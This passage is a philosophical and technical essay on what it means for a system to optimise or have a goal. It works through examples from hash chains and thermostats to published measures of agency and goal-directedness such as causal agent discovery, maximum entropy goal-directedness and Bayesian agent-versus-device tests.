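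The hash chain is a counterexample in the other direction, because nobody can in practice predict its output without computing it, yet it doesn't look like an optimiser. Lack of knowledge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for something to look like an optimiser. The bubble argument works better against the rule that people should speak of optimisation only when they have no better description. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human as having goals, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine.

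But knowing how a program works doesn't lower its score on Yudkowsky's formula. Someone who has read the mining loop's code knows in advance that the returned hash will pass, yet the score is still 20 bits because it depends on how rarely a hash passes without the search.

A similar disagreement about draughts arose in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Researchers had developed a program that plays provably correct moves from the starting position. One commenter suggested that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, playing draughts no longer required optimisation, because a program could do it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another replied that it would be odd to call something an optimisation problem only until people find the solution. Producing a solution can still take optimisation even when the solution is known.

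### Whether a part can be the optimiser

Flint's essay, *The ground of optimization*, avoids some of these difficulties because it compares a system's starting states with the states it later reaches. With the cap on, the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. A water molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. The cap and the pebble therefore both fail Flint's test, whether or not anyone designed them.

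In the liver example, Flint considers the whole system of a person who wants to make money and the economy around them. This is an optimising system because it tends towards a higher bank balance and can overcome many obstacles. But Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimises. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether a fuel pump is the true source of a car's motion. The car needs the pump to move, but no single part is the source of its motion.

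This answer is convincing for the liver but less helpful for the problem that led Filan to write his essay. Programmers who suspect that a trained network contains an optimiser are asking about a part of the system, and they have to decide whether to use the network before they know what the whole system will do. Flint does accept that people can separate the optimising part in some systems, such as a robot that moves a vase.

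The short note *Optimizer* suggests a way to find such a part. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and one state leads to optimisation while the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. But a liver also passes this test, because replacing a healthy one with a failed one would stop its owner from earning money. A car's fuel pump would pass too.

The note also suggests testing how much a part's surroundings can change while it still optimises successfully. This test helps more with the liver. A liver transplanted into a monk with no bank account would still remove toxins from the blood but would no longer affect a bank balance. Its effect on money therefore depends on its surroundings, whereas it would clean the blood in any suitable body.

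One of Filan's readers proposed a different test for parts. An optimiser must be able to detect the state of some system and affect it in at least two ways, and what it detects must influence what it does so that an objective tends to increase. The bottle cap fails because it detects nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the contents of the blood, which are a very poor guide to the bank balance, so it does not count as optimising the balance. The commenter accepted bubbles as a borderline case, since they qualify only if one says they have the option of moving in another direction.

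### A player with a hidden backup

The cap and the liver make a large difference to a result without being optimisers for it. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan considers the opposite case, an optimiser whose absence would not make the result worse. He adapts a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so Alice seems responsible for the killing even though she could not have avoided it.

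In Filan's version, he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays very badly or disappears. Suppose Filan has a 70% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points. If optimising for a goal means making it more likely than it would be without the optimiser, Filan is not optimising to win, and even seems to be optimising to lose.

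Yudkowsky's measure largely avoids this result if its baseline is a world with no optimisation, because that excludes Shin as well as Filan. Random moves rarely win a game of Go against a competent opponent, so a win still gets a high score. But the score depends only on the win, so it would be the same if Shin had played instead. Filan thinks that Flint's definition also handles the case correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is.

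One reader doubted that the counterexample works. If Filan wanted his side to win by any means, not letting Shin play would be a mistake, so it would make sense to say he was optimising poorly. He might instead want to win by himself or to have fun, and could be doing well at either. The reader acknowledged that the right choice of goal can always make someone look successful, and would therefore require the goal to be simple.

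The same reader thought Filan's ignorance of Shin was a harder problem. A hypothetical woman, Alice, has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Alice loves paintings and presses the button regularly. A definition based only on results would imply that her goal is to destroy paintings.

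The reader's solution is to consider all the worlds Alice might be in, given her evidence, since the button would create paintings in most of them. But someone has to decide how likely each world is. If they use the same probabilities for every agent, agents with different expectations will look foolish. If they use Alice's own expectations, they first have to find these out by learning how she represents the world.

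The mining loop has no beliefs that could be mistaken, but other computers can often do its job. If one computer on the Bitcoin network breaks down, the others will still find a nonce for the next block, usually within minutes, so that computer makes almost no difference to whether a block with a low enough hash appears. While it is running, though, it compares every hash with the target and rejects those that fail, just as it would if it were the only computer mining.

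## Thermostats and wasps: whether a goal requires sensitivity to input

One of Filan's readers ruled out the bottle cap as an optimiser because it detects nothing and can do only one thing. By the same reasoning, many people would say that a program can pursue a goal only if it is sensitive to its input. "Sensitive to input" can mean at least three things.

### Responsive, reliable and adaptive systems

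A system is *responsive* if its output changes when its input changes. It is *reliable* if its output stays good by a single standard as the input changes. It is *adaptive* if it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

The hash chain (B) is only responsive. If someone changes one letter of its input, it returns an unrelated number. The only standard its outputs all meet is that each is the millionth link of its own chain, and B performs the same steps whatever anyone does with the result.

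The mining loop (A) is also reliable, because it returns a passing nonce for every header. Whether it is adaptive depends on what it receives as input. If the Bitcoin network lowers the target, A receives the new target and looks for a lower hash. But if the network replaced SHA-256 with another hash function, A would continue to return nonces that pass the old test. With a target of 2^236, only about one in a million of them would pass the new one. A more general program takes the whole rule for success as an input:

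```
search(header, passes):
    nonce = 0
    while not passes(header, nonce):
        nonce = nonce + 1
    return nonce
```

If `passes` accepts only very high hashes, the program finds a nonce with a very high hash, and if `passes` accepts only nonces whose digits add up to 100, the program finds one of those. In this program, being adaptive means being reliable over a wider range of inputs, including the rule for what counts as a success.

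Conversely, a programmer could write the number 2^236 into A's code. The new version would do the same hashing and comparisons as A does with that target, but changing the target would not affect it. Two programs can therefore carry out the same steps on every header even though only one of them is adaptive.

### Feedback and purpose

The idea that purpose depends on a kind of sensitivity goes back at least to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

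Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify the behaviour of animals and machines by how outputs relate to inputs, deliberately leaving out internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A clock is not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a final condition. The hash chain isn't purposeful either, because its steps aren't directed towards a result that anyone could describe separately from the steps themselves.

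Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this definition is vague, and they use negative feedback to define a narrower class of behaviour, which they call teleological. In negative feedback, the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. For example, a torpedo turns left when its target is to the left. The correction has to be the right size. If a light-seeking machine starts 10 degrees off course and turns by 2.5 times its error each time, it ends up 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and misses the light. The square root program fails in a similar way when it starts from 23. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such machines with patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

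The paper claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also has a category for purposeful behaviour without feedback. Its example is a snake that strikes at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees during the strike can correct the movement. The two claims are compatible if the signals that guide the movement can arrive before it begins. The snake has to see the frog to aim, but it needs no further information once it starts moving. A purposeful action can therefore be insensitive to input while it is happening.

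### A thermostat with the wrong heater

Thermostats are not among the examples in the 1943 paper, but they are a standard case of negative feedback. A simple one works like this:

```
thermostat(temperature):
    if temperature < 20:
        return "on"
    return "off"
```

The thermostat is responsive, since its output depends on the temperature. With a heater, it is also reliable, because it keeps the room near 20 degrees in many kinds of weather. But it isn't adaptive. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider a heater altered to cool the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat would still switch the heater on, and the room would get colder, so the thermostat would never switch it off.

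An engineer could build a thermostat that copes with this change. Once a day, it could leave the unit on for ten minutes and off for ten minutes, and compare how the temperature changes. If the comparison shows that the unit warms the room, the thermostat turns the unit on when the room is too cold. Otherwise, it turns the unit on when the room is too warm. This thermostat adapts to only one type of change. If someone moved its sensor to the house next door, its test would show no difference between "on" and "off", and it couldn't control the original room.

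Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, used the thermostat in his essay *True Believers* (1981) to argue that there is no sharp boundary between simple devices and systems with beliefs and desires. He thought people could attribute a few beliefs to an ordinary thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But very little about the device connects these beliefs to heat or rooms. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

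Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It can also act in more ways, such as buying fuel from the cheapest dealer and checking the insulation around the windows. Each addition reduces the number of other situations the device would fit equally well, until it makes sense to describe it as having beliefs about the temperature of this particular room.

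Dennett's argument explains why a richer description can help predict what a complicated machine will do. If the boiler breaks, "it wants the room to be warm" helps to predict that the richer thermostat will try another way to warm the room. For the simple thermostat, the same sentence adds nothing to "it switches on below 20 degrees", and it leads to a false prediction when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But Dennett's additions also make the device larger and more complicated, while the daily test of "on" and "off" needs only a few extra lines of code. A system can therefore gain the ability to adapt to a particular change without coming much closer to having beliefs.

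### The wasp that repeats its inspection

Animals can also seem to have a goal until their circumstances change. The best-known example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. *Sphexishness and Capability* describes how the female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it inside. She lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and leaves, and the grubs later feed on the cricket.

In the usual story, the wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance while she inspects the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter can repeat this many times, and the wasp goes back in to check each time. This repetition makes the inspection look like a fixed routine that starts whenever the cricket reaches the entrance, rather than a sensible precaution.

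The evidence is more mixed than this. Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and follows the experiments up to the last one he could find, from 1985. He argues that cognitive scientists kept repeating the anecdote, which Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had made famous, although the actual results contrast with its clear message. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the inspection about forty times, but that wasps from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. These wasps seem to have adapted, at least to this change.

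Even a wasp that repeated the inspection forever would not clearly lack a goal. She puts the cricket back at the entrance every time, so she corrects the disturbance. A fresh inspection may also be useful if something could have entered the burrow while she was fetching the cricket. The routine only becomes wasteful when somebody keeps moving the cricket, which probably happens too rarely in nature for natural selection to have prepared wasps for it.

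The mining loop can get stuck in the same way. Suppose none of the first thousand nonces passes, and someone resets the nonce to 0 whenever it reaches 1,000. A would repeat the same thousand trials for ever because it keeps no record of them, but it would still compare every hash with the target. A system that repeats itself endlessly therefore has no memory of its failures, or doesn't use it, but it may still be selecting something.

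Philosophers now use the word "sphexish" for behaviour of this type. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies it to systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle rules of thumb that stop serving the goal when the inputs change a little. He treats it as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same instincts could fail with cryptocurrencies. Most people would still say that the trader wants to make money, because he could notice the losses and change his methods, which makes him much less sphexish than his rules of thumb.

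### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot that, unlike the trader, can't notice that its methods have stopped working. It moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything whose blue value is above a threshold. Anyone watching it would conclude that its goal is to reduce the number of blue objects in the world.

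Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram each time it enters and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to get rid of the blue. In another test, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot does nothing to prevent this and doesn't correct for it afterwards, so it now shoots at yellow objects. If the robot had an added module with human intelligence but no control over the laser, the module would understand the mistake, but the robot would keep shooting at yellow objects.

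Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He considers attributing a more complicated goal to it, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. He rejects this as overfitting, meaning that the description fits the known behaviour so closely that it explains nothing. In his view, the robot's builders had the goal of reducing blue, and the robot itself isn't minimising anything.

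One of his reasons is that the robot follows its program exactly. This can't be enough, because it is true of every program, including one that plans carefully and learns from its mistakes. The hologram and the lens are better evidence, because they show that the robot responds to blue light but is reliable only in the surroundings its builders expected. The robot also doesn't adapt, since it would keep firing at blue objects even if someone replaced its laser with a device that sprayed blue paint.

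An early commenter on the post wrote that the main problem is that the robot's decisions are not controlled by how the future depends on them. The commenter later tried to turn this idea into a way to identify a system's goals. A fact about the world is a better candidate for the goal of an action if the way it depends on the action helps explain why the system chose that action. For example, that heating makes a room warmer helps explain why someone with cold hands turned on the heater.

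This proposal excludes the trivial utility function, which gives a score of 1 to whatever the system does. For that function, O is the action itself. Every action depends on itself in the same way, so this dependence can't explain why the system chose one action over another. But the proposal remained a sketch. The commenter warned that it might turn out to be "just stupid" and later decided that a draft of the first planned post wasn't good enough to publish.

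Another commenter imagined a second robot that behaves like Alexander's but plans its actions. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assigns a negative value to blue cells, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It therefore searches for actions that score well on an explicit objective, as the definition in Hubinger and colleagues requires. But like Alexander's robot, it would keep firing even if its laser sprayed blue paint, because its prediction never changes. A system can therefore search for good outcomes without adapting to the real effects of its actions. One participant suggested that the robot wants whatever action leads to the fewest blue cells in its current model. This describes the search correctly, but it defines the robot's goal in terms of its model rather than the world.

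### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast an agent with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

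They illustrate the definition with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

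If it chooses left, the chance is only 0.30. Changing *p* and *q* gives these results:

| *p* (goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |

In the third row the mouse usually slips to the side it did not choose, so it should choose left to reach the cheese on the right. In general, choosing right is better than choosing left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

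The causal diagram for this example has three ordinary variables in a row:

choice → position → cheese

Each ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, called its mechanism, which determines how it behaves. The mechanism of the position is *p*, the mechanism of the cheese is *q*, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism and draws an arrow from it to a second if the second changes while the rest are held fixed. Changing *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 can change the mouse's decision rule, and so can changing *q* from 0.9 to 0.1. The diagram therefore has arrows from *p* and *q* to the decision rule, opposite in direction to those between the ordinary variables. These arrows show that the mouse chooses because of what its choice will lead to.

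If the experimenter sets *q* to 0.5, the mouse has the same chance of finding cheese on either side. The formula is then 0 for every *p*, and the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese leads to nothing else in the diagram, so no similar test can show that the mouse wants it as a way of getting something else.

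In the other test, the experimenter sets *p* to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always settles ties in the same way, so the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is. The method therefore classifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility that the decision serves.

This last test is important because a system could respond to every change without having a goal. Suppose the hash chain took *p* and *q* as input, and the last bit of its output decided between left and right. Changing *q* would change its choice about half the time, so it would be adaptive on a literal reading. But the choice would still change with *p* at 0.5, when nothing depended on it, so the method would not count it as a decision.

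The diagram shows which variable a system responds to but not which values it prefers. A mouse that feared cheese and always chose the side less likely to have it would produce the same arrows. Determining whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese also requires looking at its choices.

### Which changes count

The mouse can't adapt to a change it knows nothing about, so Kenton and colleagues imagine many trials, with the mouse learning from earlier ones. A change to a mechanism lasts for all the trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter records the mouse's decision rule once the rule has stopped changing. In this example, the mouse counts as an agent even though it receives no input within a trial.

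How the information reaches the system also matters. A person can adapt after hearing one sentence about a change, but the simple thermostat cannot receive such a message. If rewriting its code counted as informing it, even the hash chain would be adaptive, since a programmer could turn it into anything. The definition is only useful if people first agree on which channels count as informing a system and which as replacing it.

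Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues hold that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater were altered. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most reinforcement learners the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes and in general isn't an agent. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

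The choice of variables can also change the result. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds and which gives correct or incorrect readings. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is a decision that serves correctness. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. They accept this and point out that each description makes sense in its own context, but their method therefore finds agents only relative to a chosen list of variables.

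Readers objected to this in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, a forum post presenting the paper. One asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. This reader thought such questions have no objectively right answers, and that the paper's clear definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Another pointed out that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event, which makes it harder to distinguish a one-off change from a change to a mechanism.

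One of the paper's co-authors replied that evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes. On this view, evolution made the decision behind a spinal reflex, just as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning them, though he said his thoughts on them were only half developed. He also argued that the experiment is valuable even if nobody can carry it out, because thinking it through makes people's assumptions explicit.

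This is a fair defence of the method as a way of clarifying a disagreement. But allowing a system to inherit agency weakens the contrast with the rock. A rock that a mason had cut to fit the pipe would also have been larger if the pipe had been wider. It would then count as an agent together with the mason, while an identical rock that fell in by chance would not. Taken alone, the thermostat, the cut rock and the frozen policy all fail the test for the same reason.

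### A program that plans one route

All the systems so far receive some information from outside, if only over many trials. The following program has no input. Its code contains a map of one maze, and it looks for the way out:

```
solve():
    maze = (a stored map)
    for length = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        for each list of moves with this length:
            if the moves lead to the exit of maze:
                return the moves
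```

Suppose there are four moves (up, down, left and right) and the shortest way out takes ten of them. The program first rejects all 349,524 shorter lists, then tries up to 1,048,576 lists of ten moves until one leads to the exit.

This program has no input to respond to, so it isn't responsive. It succeeds in the only case it ever faces, so it can't be reliable over a range of inputs. It isn't adaptive either, because it would return the same route if someone moved a wall in the real maze. Yet it seems to be optimising while it runs. It searches through possible routes and compares each one with an explicit condition, so it meets the definition in Hubinger and colleagues as well as the mining loop does. A program that only prints the ten moves gives the same output without any search or comparison, just as a stored nonce can replace a mining loop that runs on a single header.

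Someone who thinks goals require sensitivity could reply that the program's input does vary, but internally. The part that checks a route receives a new list of moves each time, and its result decides whether the program stops. In the terms of the 1943 paper, the signals come from a stored map instead of a real maze. This reply explains why the search differs from the program that prints the answer. But it gives up the claim that a goal requires sensitivity to anything outside the program, and makes the internal mechanism decisive. It also needs a further condition, because each step of the hash chain receives a new value from the step before. The hash chain has no result that decides which candidate to keep, so the reply ends up relying on the comparison between candidates, not on sensitivity itself.

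The other possible reply is that the program would solve different mazes if someone gave it their maps. The boundary between a program and its input is partly a matter of convenience, since a programmer could turn the stored map into an input by changing two lines of code. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) similarly proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. An experimenter could do this with the maze program by moving the exit on the stored map and checking whether the route changes.

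This reply accepts that a program can have a goal without receiving any input, as long as it can deal with other cases. The reply also has to limit the changes that someone may make to the program. The program that prints ten moves would "solve" another maze if a programmer replaced the moves with the right ones, but the programmer would have to know the new route already, whereas the searching program needs only the new map. The change must therefore describe the new problem without supplying its answer.

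A small addition to the code is a problem for this second reply. Suppose a programmer adds a line that stops the program if the stored map's hash doesn't match the original map's. On the original map, the program still tests the same lists in the same order and returns the same route, but it can no longer solve any other maze. If having a goal depended on that ability, the new line would have removed the program's goal without changing its search. The line is like the neuroscientist's chip in the Frankfurt cases, which never activates but changes what would have happened in other circumstances.

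A defender could say that the extra line is a separate part, and that the rest of the program would still solve other mazes without it. This is plausible for a single, newly added line. But if a program closely mixes the search and the map, someone would have to decide which parts to keep and which to change, much as users of the causal diagrams have to choose their variables.

### When each kind of sensitivity is needed

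Whether a goal requires sensitivity therefore depends on whether the system is a solver or a steering system. A solver needs none of the three kinds of sensitivity if searching through candidates by an explicit standard is enough to have an objective. The maze program does such a search without any input. Anyone who rejects that assumption can deny that the program has an objective, but then has to explain why the same search gains one when a programmer makes the map an input.

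A steering system has to be reliable, because bringing about a result in a single situation may be an accident, as with the rock that falls into a pipe. It also has to be responsive if different situations require different actions. A thermostat that always returned "on" couldn't keep a room at 20 degrees in both January and July. But if the same action works everywhere, a system can be reliable without being responsive, like a bottle cap that keeps water in by doing the same thing every day.

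Responding to input is never enough to give a system a goal, as the hash chain shows. A steering system that reliably meets a standard has a goal if only its behaviour in the expected surroundings matters and someone has a reason for the standard other than that behaviour. Under these conditions the thermostat has a goal, and so does the robot that shoots at blue, in a world without holograms or strange lenses. Those who also expect a system to pursue its goal when its actions stop working will say that neither has one.

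An adaptive system has a stronger kind of goal if three conditions hold. It must learn about the change through its ordinary inputs, not through new code. Its response must disappear when its actions make no difference, as the mouse's does when *p* is 0.5. Someone must also specify which variables matter and where the system ends. Adaptiveness still comes in degrees. The thermostat with the daily test adapts to a heater that cools but not to a sensor in the wrong house, while a person who wanted a warm room would probably cope with both.

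## Measuring goals from behaviour: agents in small grid worlds

If having a goal comes in degrees, the degree might be measurable. Several researchers have tried to measure it using Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict what it does. For example, an observer who assumes that a mouse wants cheese may predict its next turn better than one who assumes nothing. The observer can calculate the size of this improvement without looking inside the mouse.

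### How much a goal improves a prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version of this number maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can tell which one has the cheese. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function *U* is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

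To turn this goal into a prediction, the observer also needs to assume something about how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) They then use whichever of these behaviours predicts the mouse best, and compare it with guessing at random:

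MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(*D* | *Pa*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy π′ is one of the most random policies for *U*. The sum covers every decision *D*. *Pa* is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and *n* is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

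The mouse makes one decision with two options. If π′ moves towards the cheese with probability *q*, its score is

0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1/2).

The score is highest, at 0.19, when *q* = 0.8. It drops to 0.15 at *q* = 0.9, because the more confident prediction is penalised more when the mouse turns the wrong way. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

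For a single decision, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2. Doubling every value of *U* would halve the best β and leave the score unchanged, so the units of utility don't matter. If the mouse's choice had no effect on whether it got the cheese, its score would be 0.

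A mouse that *avoided* the cheese with probability 0.8 would also score 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler version, which measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad.

The same calculation works for the mining loop. Suppose it has to choose one of 2^32 nonces, and *U* is 1 if the nonce passes and 0 otherwise. With a target of 2^236, about 2^12 of the nonces pass. The most random policy that always succeeds gives each of these a probability of 2^−12, compared with 2^−32 under random guessing. The loop therefore scores 20 bits (one bit is 0.69 of the units above), as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. But the loop always returns the *smallest* passing nonce. If *U* is 1 only for that nonce, the score rises to 32 bits. When two goals both fit, MEG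 gives the more specific one a higher score, even though a miner doesn't care which passing nonce the loop returns.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can look for the utility function with the highest score. This only works if the candidates exclude the trivial utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does and would give every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer restrict the goal to variables other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative, since the text is the model's own action.

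They also prove that if a system affects a distant result only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer result is at least as high. For example, suppose Filan's liver affects his bank balance only by changing the chemicals in his blood. Its score for the chemicals is then at least as high as its score for the money. This supports the view that "removes toxins" describes the liver better than "makes its owner rich", although the two scores could be equal. The theorem also means that if an animal wanted food only to survive, MEG could not show that survival was the real goal.

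### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid with 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

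The first experiment started with policies that usually made the best move and increased their share of random moves from 10% to 90%. It used two scores, one of which was for the actual reward. For the other, a small neural network was trained to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
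|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to 0 as the behaviour becomes more random, as expected. More surprisingly, at 10% the actual reward predicts the agent much worse than the network's utility function does, although the agent's best moves are best for the actual reward. The likely reason is that MEG models a goal-directed system as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This agent's random moves are just as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else, so it looks almost indifferent to the penalty.

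The second experiment used the best possible policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score fell overall because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36. Whatever the size of the goal, the agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares still predicted its behaviour well.

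With one goal square, the best utility function found scored 34.3, lower than the actual reward's 37.8. If the actual reward is among the candidates, the best candidate should score at least as high. But training a neural network doesn't always find the best candidate, so the method gives only a lower bound, and a low score may just mean that the search failed.

The scores also depend on where the observer watches the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a later version of the method could change the environment and measure again, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by how they adapt to such changes.

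### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but an explanation without a goal may fit the behaviour better. A falling stone, for example, reaches the ground much more reliably than a randomly moving one would. But as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path.

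They therefore compare two hypotheses. A *device* is a system that the observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is one that the observer describes by the function it optimises. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all the goals it allows. M_d is the probability of the same actions under the device hypothesis, averaged over all its rules.

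Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and to what is in front of it: a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours. This makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device hypothesis starts without a known rule, and its predictions are updated after each move. The first time a situation occurs, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time that situation occurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

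An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The hypothesis that the agent is pursuing one of these goals allows for mistakes by averaging over all possible error rates. If there is only one best move at each of 25 steps and the agent always makes it, this behaviour has a probability of 1/26 under the correct goal, compared with (1/4)^25, or about one in 10^15, under random guessing.

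The table below lists −ln M for each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better prediction. The difference between the two numbers determines the odds.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device, by nearly 300 million to 1 |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device, by about 110 billion to 1 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, by about 940 to 1 |
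| reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, by about 12 to 1 |

The trip to the blue balloon was inefficient, but it is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The trip was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule had more chances to fail.

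The random case shows a weakness in the method. The device hypothesis gets a probability of 92%, but giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the triangle is either an agent or a device, so one hypothesis can get a high probability even if both predict badly.

The results also depend on which goals and rules the observer allows. In another run, the triangle changed direction partway through and went to a different balloon. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. Similarly, the observer could not consider whether the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid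 them, because none of the four goals was about walls.

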